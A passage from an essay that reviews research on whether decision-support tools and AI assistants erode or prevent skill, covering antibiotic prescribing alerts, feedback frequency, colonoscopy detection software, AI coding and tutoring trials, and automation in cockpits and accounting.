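In May 2006, about three and a half years into the program, gatifloxacin left the market because it could disturb patients' blood sugar. Moxifloxacin, another fluoroquinolone, replaced it. The team chose not to extend the program to moxifloxacin because they thought doctors might have absorbed the guidelines by then and no longer need it.

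Prescribers apparently still needed the program. While it covered gatifloxacin, 39 of 44 prescriptions (88.6 percent) followed the guidelines, compared with 59 of 115 (51.3 percent) for moxifloxacin, which it did not cover. Unjustified fluoroquinolone prescriptions rose from 1.3 percent to 8.6 percent of respiratory visits in the sample, while justified ones hardly changed.

The size of the effect is less clear than these figures suggest. Azithromycin is the natural comparison because the program still covered it, but adherence to the guidelines fell there too, from 71.0 to 52.5 percent of prescriptions. Gifford and colleagues report that this difference was not significant, although a simple chi-square test on their counts gives a p value of about 0.03. Adherence fell by 37 points for fluoroquinolones and about 19 for azithromycin, so on this comparison removing the program accounts for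 a loss of around 19 points, with a rough 95 percent interval from a loss of 40 to a gain of 2. The loss is about 34 points if the comparison is with antibiotics the program never covered, for which adherence fell only from 16.4 to 13.0 percent.

After 2006, the azithromycin program still gave doctors at the same institution guidance on the same infections whenever they tried to prescribe that drug. Some of them must have been told that bronchitis did not call for azithromycin and then, perhaps a week later, prescribed moxifloxacin for it. A doctor who had learned the principle should have applied it to both drugs.

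The doctors may instead have learned the principle but not acted on it. Gifford and colleagues think some may have clicked through the program to get their prescription without reading the reasons. Others may have known the guidelines but given in to time pressure or to a patient who wanted antibiotics. When the program ended, doctors also lost some institutional backing for saying no, and they no longer had to record a reason that colleagues might later read.

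All the withdrawal studies measure what doctors do with the system off. That is what matters to patients, but it doesn't establish what doctors learned, because a doctor can know the right answer and still not give it. We can't tell from prescribing records whether a doctor never learned the guidelines or learned them and was in a hurry. A short written test before and after withdrawal would have helped a lot. The Maryland clinics also kept taking on new trainees and part-time staff, so some of the doctors prescribing moxifloxacin may have had little exposure to the program.

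A randomised trial in Boston and Los Angeles deals with some of these difficulties. It assigned 248 clinicians at 47 practices to one or more of three interventions to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescribing, or to none, for 18 months. One displayed alternatives to the antibiotic in the electronic record, one prompted clinicians to justify it in writing, and one emailed them each month to compare their prescribing with that of the best performers. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing in the year after the interventions ended.

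| Group | When the interventions ended | A year later | Change compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | +3.8 points |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | +6.5 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | +3.9 points |

The last column is simple subtraction and does not adjust for clinicians who received more than one intervention. After a year, only the peer comparison group was still doing significantly better than the control group. The researchers suggested that clinicians may quickly notice when a prompt disappears from the record, and that being compared with colleagues may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image.

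That may be right, but the peer comparison group's rate rose about as much as the rate in the group that saw suggested alternatives. It started lower, so it could rise further before becoming indistinguishable from the control group's. The effect of written justification faded fastest. Having to give reasons evidently made clinicians more careful while the requirement lasted, but the care didn't become a habit.

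Some effects of decision support last after it is removed. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) covers a randomised trial at 60 primary care practices in Chicago, which followed clinicians for 12 months after the support stopped. The effect on unnecessary prostate cancer screening did not last, but the reduction in unnecessary urine testing did. One possible reason is that patients ask for prostate screening but seldom ask for urine tests, so doctors who stop ordering urine tests face little pressure to resume.

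*Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* found that clinicians in 29 practices kept about half of their improvement in prescribing after they stopped receiving feedback that compared them with their peers. They prescribed antibiotics in 35.2 percent of visits before the programme, 23.0 percent during it, and 28.9 percent in the 14 months after the feedback stopped. But the programme also included a teaching session, which may explain some of the lasting improvement, and without a comparison group it's hard to say how much prescribing would have fallen anyway.

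Doctors sometimes say they have learned what a program can teach them. In *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing*, an interview study of a tool that helps general practitioners take patients off stomach-acid drugs, several said they had stopped using the tool because they now knew its main message. They could well be right, since the tool has one main message. But the blood-bank questionnaires were a poor guide to who had learned, so these doctors' prescriptions would be better evidence than what they say about themselves.

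Reminder trials might miss learning if the same doctors treat patients with and without reminders. *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare* reports a trial of this kind, with 15 physicians at one health centre. The paper suggests that the physicians applied what they had learned from the reminders to the other patients too, which would have made the reminders look less effective than they were. Any trial that randomises patients rather than doctors has this weakness. However, the trial did not measure the learning, and McDonald's crossover should have detected at least a large effect of this sort.

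### Whether frequent correction makes people worse

The evidence so far suggests that experienced workers often go back to their old habits. The idea that correction could leave people worse off comes from research on how people learn movements.

Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter reviewed this research in their 1984 paper *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*. They pointed out that many experiments had tested learners only while they were still receiving feedback. When experimenters took the feedback away, the groups that had received the most sometimes did worse. Salmoni and colleagues proposed that frequent feedback guides people to the right answer during practice, and that people come to depend on it. This idea became known as the guidance hypothesis.

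Suppose someone is throwing balls at a target behind a curtain, and a helper calls out each miss, such as "ten centimetres left". The thrower can improve just by aiming ten centimetres further right. They don't have to notice how a good throw feels, because the helper's information is better than their own. When the helper leaves, they have no practised way of telling a good throw from a bad one. Constant corrections may also lead them to adjust for tiny, random errors and never settle on a consistent throw.

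Carolee Winstein and Schmidt tested this in *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning* (1990). In one of their experiments, people learned to move a lever in a particular pattern. One group saw their error after every attempt, while the other saw it after an average of 50 percent of attempts, often at first and then less and less. The groups performed about equally well during practice, but the 50 percent group was more accurate on a test without feedback a day later.

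The idea that people learn motor skills better with less frequent feedback became a textbook finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than textbooks suggest. *Meta-analysis of the Reduced Relative Feedback Frequency Effect on Motor Learning and Performance* (McKay and colleagues, 2022) combined 75 experiments with 2,228 participants. It found no significant effect of reducing feedback, either during practice or on later tests, and signs that selective publication had inflated the estimates. It concluded that the evidence was too weak to settle the matter either way. Some studies have found the opposite effect. *Frequent Feedback Enhances Complex Motor Skill Learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998) reported that people learning a slalom movement on a ski simulator did better with frequent feedback.

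Even if the guidance hypothesis holds for moving levers, it may not hold for diagnosis. Feedback such as "ten centimetres left" helps with the next throw and not much else. A critic that explains why an enzyme-treated cell can't rule out a certain antibody gives a reason that also applies to the next patient, and someone who has understood it no longer needs the message. The hypothesis probably fits better with critics that only mark a mistake or supply the correct answer, as most spelling checkers do.

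One part of the hypothesis could apply to both, however. A person who knows that a check is coming has less reason to look for mistakes, however good the explanations are. *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?* (2005), by Dennis Galletta and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh, offers a hint of this. Students proofread a business letter with a word processor's spelling and grammar checker on or off. With it off, students with strong verbal test scores averaged about 5 errors and weaker students about 12. With it on, the averages were about 16 and 17. The stronger students could catch most of the errors themselves, but apparently stopped doing so when the software seemed to be doing the job.

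This is a loss in aided performance. It shows that people may set their skill aside while a checker is running, and they might regain it as soon as the checker is off. The loss would become deskilling only if they left the skill unused for far longer than the experiment lasted.

A much larger body of research shows that feedback in general does not reliably improve performance. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 effects based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but in over a third of cases, people who received feedback did worse than people who did not.

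Some of those negative results must be due to chance. With about 39 observations per effect, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.32. If the true effect had been 0.41 everywhere, about one in ten estimates would still have come out below zero. Many more than that did, so feedback probably does real harm in some circumstances.

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation was that feedback helps when it directs people's attention to the task, and tends to fail when it makes them think about themselves, for instance by threatening their self-esteem. This is mildly encouraging for machine critics, because a comment about a particular drug in a particular plan is about the task, and being corrected by a program may be less humiliating than being corrected by a senior colleague. But feedback did little on the most complex tasks, and diagnosis is surely one of those. The analysis also dealt mainly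 with performance, not with what people could do weeks after the feedback stopped, so the average gain of 0.41 doesn't show that feedback taught people anything lasting.

### AI suggestions on people's own drafts

Language models have made it easy to get comments on almost any piece of writing, and the people who use them this way mostly care about the piece in front of them. In late 2024, the organisers of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, sent peer reviewers AI-generated suggestions on reviews they had already submitted, which the reviewers were free to ignore. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of the system that covered more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers revised about a quarter of them, and the revised reviews were clearer and more informative.

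The trial did not measure whether those reviewers wrote clearer reviews the following year. Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement of a paper. If that is typical, reviewers might learn some habits of presentation, such as naming the missing study instead of saying that "prior work" is missing, but they would be less likely to learn to judge papers better.

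People also have to think about a suggestion to learn from it, and *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) shows how often students don't. Students on a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and a language model then made eight suggestions for improving each draft. The researchers designed four of the eight to be bad. One introduced a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a research proposal.

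The researchers randomly assigned students either to only accept or reject each suggestion, or to also write a brief justification for each decision. The main comparison covered 129 students.

| | Plain accept or reject | With written justification |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

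The justification requirement cut acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points without making students reject good ones. Without it, the typical student accepted between two and three of the four flawed suggestions. Nearly a third accepted all eight suggestions, taking a median of 53 seconds in total. All of these students had written a draft first, so doing some of the thinking themselves did not stop them from accepting changes that made the draft worse.

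The students' explanations are less reassuring than the percentages. Students who accepted bad suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some repeated the same few words for suggestion after suggestion. Of those who rejected the dubious theory, 18 said only that it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it, and just 14 questioned whether it was true. Students who reject a fabricated theory only because it doesn't help their argument would presumably accept one that does.

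Tao and colleagues worry that requiring a justification mostly helps students who already know enough to see what is wrong. The early blood-bank tutor had the same limit. Writing a reason makes people use what they know but can't supply missing knowledge. Requiring a justification may also have worked partly by hinting that some suggestions were suspect, and it certainly gave students more time to think, since writing reasons took longer.

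Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the 65 percent is a poor measure of how often students accept bad advice in ordinary use. More importantly for skill, the experiment covered a single session and did not test students later without the AI. The antibiotic trial used a similar method and gives some reason for caution. Clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions in writing prescribed better for 18 months, but they lost much of their advantage within a year after the requirement ended.

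There seems to be no good test of how well people write unaided after years of automated correction. Such a test would need to measure spelling separately from argument, since a writer could lose one and keep the other. A comparison group is hard to find because spelling checkers have been standard in word processors for decades, and anyone who has avoided them for that long is probably unusual in other ways that affect their writing.

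## The case that skill is lost when the machine goes first

People keep a skill by using it, and a machine that answers first removes most of the chances to use it. A doctor who spends a year approving a machine's treatment plans should get worse at recalling and weighing the possible drugs, though perhaps no worse at judging a finished plan.

A doctor who drafts each plan before the machine critiques it keeps practising every step, even if the critique teaches the doctor nothing, as seems to have happened with the Maryland antibiotic prescribers. People who hold this view therefore expect machine-first aids to erode skill and machine critics to leave it roughly unchanged.

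Several studies have measured how well people perform alone after using a machine that helps before they have an answer. Hardly any have done the same for people who used a critic, so the claim that critics are harmless rests mostly on the reasoning above.

### Unaided colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor who examines the inside of the body with a flexible camera) searches the bowel lining for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Computer-aided detection software analyzes the live video from the camera and marks suspicious spots on the screen.

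Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after AI software arrived in late 2021. They compared 795 from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived to give the doctors time to get used to it. The centres belonged to a trial in which the software turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

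The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89). If the patients before and after were alike, doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

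The study has no comparison group of doctors who went without the software, so its estimate of AI's effect includes the effect of anything else that changed that winter. One large change was that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software on. Patients from a waiting list may simply have fewer adenomas.

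Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, both of which would normally raise detection. But they had no record of why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, which limits what a statistical adjustment can correct. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, and doctors who hurry find less. Zhou also found it unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to the unaided group.

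The colonoscopies with the software on make the case-mix explanation more plausible. An earlier randomised trial found that this software raises detection by about 20 percent in relative terms, so doctors who started at 28.4 percent should have reached about 34 percent with its help, but they reached 25.3 percent. Detection in the second period was therefore lower than expected whether the software was on or off. A change in the patients would explain this, but so would doctors having started to look less carefully both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefits by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse.

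It is also unclear how the doctors could have lost their skill. By the study's count, they did 795 unaided colonoscopies in the first period and 648 in the second, a drop of less than a fifth. The counts leave out screening examinations, so unaided practice may have fallen further, but doctors with 28 years of experience don't normally lose skill in three months while still doing the task every other day.

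A change of habit is a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working alone, and they cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when detection software was running. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov say more bluntly, in a letter to the journal, that endoscopists start looking for the software's marks instead of polyps. In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". With a reliable detector on the screen, doctors may spend less effort on vigilance and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. That could benefit patients while the software is on, but the patients in the Polish comparison were examined with it off, so they got less vigilance and no help from the detector.

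In their reply to these letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating, and outsiders have mostly treated it that way. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez classifies the evidence that reliance on AI harms performance as coming from single or weakly designed studies, which cannot show how large or lasting the harm is.

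### The Norwegian trial by level of experience

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a larger and better-planned study, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before getting the software, 100 with it and 100 after the researchers took it away. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

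The researchers expected the software to improve detection in both groups and the improvement to last after the software was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining, adenoma or not) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
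|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the software on, and the difference remained after adjustment for the patients and the doctors (odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84). The software did not help the experienced doctors. Neither group was significantly better or worse after using the software than before.

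The 36.3 percent in the table comes from a change in who was doing the work, not from a lasting gain among the inexperienced doctors. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and those three had started with below-average detection rates. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the changed mix of doctors alone would have produced 35.8 percent. Pedersen and colleagues' own model, which allows for differences between doctors, gives an odds ratio of 1.03, or practically no change. Much like the reminders in McDonald's clinic, the software improved performance while it was in use but produced no measurable learning in the beginners.

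For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A moderate loss is still possible, since the low end of that interval means a fall in detection of about 5 percentage points. The interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but the Polish interval extends up to 0.89, so both studies could be measuring the same small decline.

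The two studies may also be measuring different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when researchers counted what they found without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would fit the idea that the Polish doctors had picked up a habit of waiting for the software's marks, since a habit can fade in a few weeks while a lost skill takes retraining.

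The measures differ as well. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a sizeable fall. If the Polish doctors mainly stopped noticing tiny growths, the Norwegian trial would not have detected the same effect.

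The experienced Norwegian doctors may also not have relied on the software. It did not improve their results, some doctors disliked its sound signal, and the researchers mention aversion to algorithms as a possible reason. Doctors are unlikely to lose skill because of software they ignore, so the trial is more reassuring about these six than about veterans who come to depend on a detector.

The Norwegian trial has no group without the software either, which matters most for the beginners. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. If similar doctors without the software would have improved over that time through ordinary practice, the beginners' staying level is a form of never-skilling, and the trial would not have shown it. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped rising after an initial 300 colonoscopies, so the beginners may have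 had little improvement to lose. The last phase also had fewer cases of inflammatory bowel disease, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that difference.

Two other studies give some evidence against deskilling. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises three years of colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists in Japan. Those who started with good detection rates kept improving when they worked without the software, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. But doctors could have improved for many reasons over three years, and again all of them had access to the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with the software later performed better colonoscopies than conventionally trained colleagues. But the study compared only six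 doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises the separate worry that the software's marks may draw doctors towards trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In the study's supplementary data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per colonoscopy with the software off as with it on. The software was not randomly assigned, so the patients may have differed. But if the letter is right, doctors performed worse with the software on, and the detection rates did not show it.

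On balance, the Norwegian trial does not confirm the Polish result. It makes a large, lasting loss of skill less likely but does not rule out a temporary one.

### What kind of aid marks a polyp

People often cite the Polish study as evidence that AI makes experts worse, and one could use it against machine critics too. Whether that is fair depends on what sort of aid the study's software is, and it doesn't fit either of the usual types.

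A critiquing system needs the user's own answer as input, but the colonoscopy software takes in only the video. It marks a polyp the same way whether the doctor had already noticed it or never would have, so it cannot be reviewing the doctor's findings. The doctor also doesn't commit to a finding before the marks appear.

Yet the software also does much less than draft an answer. The doctor still has to steer the camera, flatten the folds where polyps hide, and decide whether each mark is a polyp or a bubble. During a single colonoscopy, the doctor may see some polyps before the software marks them and others only afterwards. When the doctor sees the polyp first, the mark is a confirmation. When the software is first, the doctor only has to accept or reject a suggestion, and misses a chance to practise spotting a polyp unprompted.

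The Polish result cannot show that machine critics erode skill, because no doctor in the study submitted a finding for review. It also supports the machine-first view less than that view's supporters assume, because the doctors did most of the examination themselves. The critics most similar to the tool in the study are those that interrupt during a task.

The study could still count against critics, depending on why the Polish doctors got worse. If they had too little practice at searching, then people who finish their own search before a critic comments are safe. If they had grown used to something else catching what they missed, then critics may have the same problem, as the spell-checker experiment suggested. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected significantly less when they expected computer support. Lost practice is the less convincing explanation,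 because the doctors went on doing hundreds of unaided colonoscopies.

Colonoscopy would be a good way to test this view. The software could show nothing while the doctor inspects a stretch of bowel and records any polyps, then mark any the doctor missed before the camera moves on. This would make the software a true critic while using the same detector. A trial could assign some doctors to this version and others to the ordinary one, then test everyone with the software off. That would test the view much more directly than any colonoscopy study so far, and would show whether the order in which doctor and machine respond matters when the machine's information is the same.

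### Learning to code with an assistant

Language models are a clearer case because they can give a complete answer on request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a randomised trial of how this affects learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial in full.

The participants were 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. After a warm-up, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, using a short explanation of the concepts they would need. Half could ask an AI assistant in a sidebar for help. The assistant had access to their code and could produce the correct solution at any time. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had known about the quiz in advance, but the researchers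 had also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

The engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent (p = 0.01). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unassisted group's score, though Anthropic describes it as scoring 17 percent lower. The engineers with the assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that could have been due to chance.

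The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find an error in code and explain it. Shen and Tamkin also report that conceptual understanding and code reading suffered. Anthropic's explanation is that the engineers without AI ran into more errors while they worked, many involving concepts in the quiz, and had to resolve them on their own. This is what we would expect on the machine-first view, because the engineers who used the assistant ran into fewer errors and so had less practice finding them.

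Not everyone with the assistant did badly. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the participants by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
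| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The assistant apparently did no harm to the 12 people in the first three rows, who averaged about 69 percent, level with the engineers who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent.

The highest and lowest scores in the table don't fit well with the idea that order is what matters. People who let the machine write the code first and then questioned it scored highest, while those who used it somewhat like a critic, giving it their own code to check and repair, scored lowest. The latter were also the slowest, taking 31 minutes compared with around 20 for those who delegated everything.

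This is very weak evidence, because the groups had only two and four people. Participants also chose how to work, and someone who is already lost is more likely to ask for repeated repairs, so weak understanding may have led to the behaviour rather than resulted from it. Still, it is a warning that a person can write a first attempt, have it reviewed and learn very little if the review just supplies a working fix. Anthropic notes that these participants asked plenty of questions but used the answers to solve the problem rather than to clarify their understanding.

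Other experiments have found that access to a machine that can give the answer does not always hurt learning, and can even help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of this research, describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was mainly participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts who gained, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another trial in the overview, by Fan and colleagues, 117 people wrote better essays with ChatGPT and showed no detectable difference in what they had learned.

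Studies repeatedly find that people who delegate to AI do worst, but always among people who chose to delegate. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had requested help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been the ones who wanted help. Yao (2026), who follows 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but gain different amounts of skill, depending on whether the AI replaced their practice or added to it.

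### Giving up sooner

A machine that answers instantly might also affect how long people are willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested this with 1,222 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems, half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution beforehand, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Because their pay did not depend on correct answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

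The second experiment repeated this with more people and better controls, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table gives the results for the final problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment (people analysed) | Correct, after AI | Correct, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
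| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The rule kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, so it removed weak solvers mainly from the control group. The second experiment fixed this by using a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

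All three experiments still show a modest effect on performance, while the effect on persistence is clear in reading but uncertain in fractions. It is striking that about 15 minutes with an assistant made any difference.

As in the coding trial, the damage was concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant that way, and they got 65 percent of the final problems right. Those who asked for hints got 76 percent, about the same as the control group's 77. People who had the assistant but said they did not use it got 89 percent. Leaving the assistant unused would not have improved their arithmetic, so they must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the short pretest found no significant difference. Such differences probably also explain some of the gap between people who asked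 for hints and people who asked for answers.

The fraction experiments are relevant to critics because participants saw the correct solution on the same screen whenever they submitted a wrong answer. The control group therefore tried each problem first and got a simple correction after each mistake, while the AI group could get the solution before trying. The control group did better alone afterwards. This gives some direct support to the idea that review after an attempt is safer than help before it. However, no group worked without corrections, so the experiments cannot show whether the corrections did any good.

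Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in persistence. After seeing a problem solved in seconds, people may come to feel that a minute of effort is too long. They may also miss the chance to learn what they can do, and so not expect effort to pay off. Both explanations seem plausible, but the tests came immediately after the assistant was removed, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. The participants also had little reason to persist, whereas people with a job to do might carry on despite their frustration.

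### Skills lost and skills never learned

These experiments provide much less evidence of deskilling than people often assume. The engineers in Anthropic's trial had no knowledge of Trio to lose. They failed to learn it over an afternoon, which is never-skilling, and the same goes for most of the studies in the overview of skill formation. Liu and colleagues' participants could already do fractions and would not have forgotten how in 15 minutes. They had less practice just before the test and perhaps less patience, which is neither deskilling nor never-skilling. Of the recent studies, only the colonoscopy ones looked for the loss of an established skill, and only the Polish one reported it.

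Older research on automation has better examples of loss. Modern cockpits automate much of the flying and navigation, and many pilots seldom do either by hand. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was running tended to do worse at these tasks.

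The pilots must all once have been able to do these things to qualify, so this looks like deskilling, although Casner's group had no scores from earlier in their careers to compare. The result also suggests that hand skills and thinking skills fade at different rates. But the evidence on hand skills is mixed, because Budzyń and colleagues, in defending their own result, cite a different aviation study in which automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

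In *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (2020), Volz and Dorneich taught people to plan flights by hand and found that those who then relied on automation got worse at doing it themselves. Training the participants first makes this a clearer demonstration of skill loss than the simulator study, but people would probably lose such a newly learned skill faster than a professional would lose an established one.

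The case closest to ordinary office work comes from accounting. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a company that stopped using software that had handled its accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Its accountants then found they no longer knew how to do parts of the work. While the software did the calculations, as it had for years, neither they nor their managers had much reason to notice the loss. The evidence comes from interviews at one company, not tests, so it does not show how much the accountants had forgotten. Some of the difficulty may also have come from newer staff who had never learned the work.

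In the cockpit and the accounting office, the machine did whole parts of the job for long periods while people did little more than watch. That is far more than a mark on a colonoscopy screen does, and about as far from critiquing as an aid can get. An accountant who calculated each year's depreciation and then had a program check it would still be doing the calculation when the program was withdrawn.

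## Does the order matter, or what the machine says back?

An accountant who calculates depreciation before a program checks it may still make the same mistake every year. Much may depend on whether the program marks the figure wrong and explains why, or just shows its own figure. These two kinds of reply had quite different effects on learning in the experiment that comes closest to comparing them. People who recommend deciding before consulting the machine often treat them as the same, since the person goes first in both.

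### Why an attempt should help

Producing an answer is useful practice even if it gets no reply. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people do better later if they have retrieved or generated an answer than if they have only read one.

An attempt also gives people an error of their own to learn from. A doctor who prescribes a beta blocker to a patient with asthma and then reads the warning discovers a gap in their knowledge, whereas one who reads the warning first may agree with it and never notice that it was new to them. This benefit depends on a reply that makes clear the choice was a mistake.

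If skill depends mostly on practice, making a decision before seeing the machine's response should protect that skill, whatever the response is. But a poor response will waste much of the attempt if people learn mainly from their own errors.

Teachers also disagree about whether to explain a problem before students try it. Some favour "productive failure", in which students struggle with a problem before anyone explains how to solve it. *Inquiry-Based Mathematics Education* (2022), a critique of teaching through inquiry, argues for explicit explanations first and problems later. The two sides may have different learners in mind. A beginner who can't start a problem hasn't made a particular error that someone could explain, which was roughly the trouble with the first version of the blood-bank tutor.

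The kind of explanation matters too, regardless of the order. *Inquiry-Based Mathematics Education* describes an experiment in which 129 students learned to find the maximum or minimum value of a quantity. Those who read explanations of the underlying principle did substantially better on unfamiliar problems than those who read explanations of the procedure.

### The nutrition experiments

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn more from an AI's advice if they decide before seeing it. Online participants looked at pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on knowing one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat.

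Every participant answered three questions about each of eight facts, each involving a different meal. The first question measured what they already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third measured what they had learned. The 24 questions appeared in a mixed order, and the typical paid participant finished in about six minutes.

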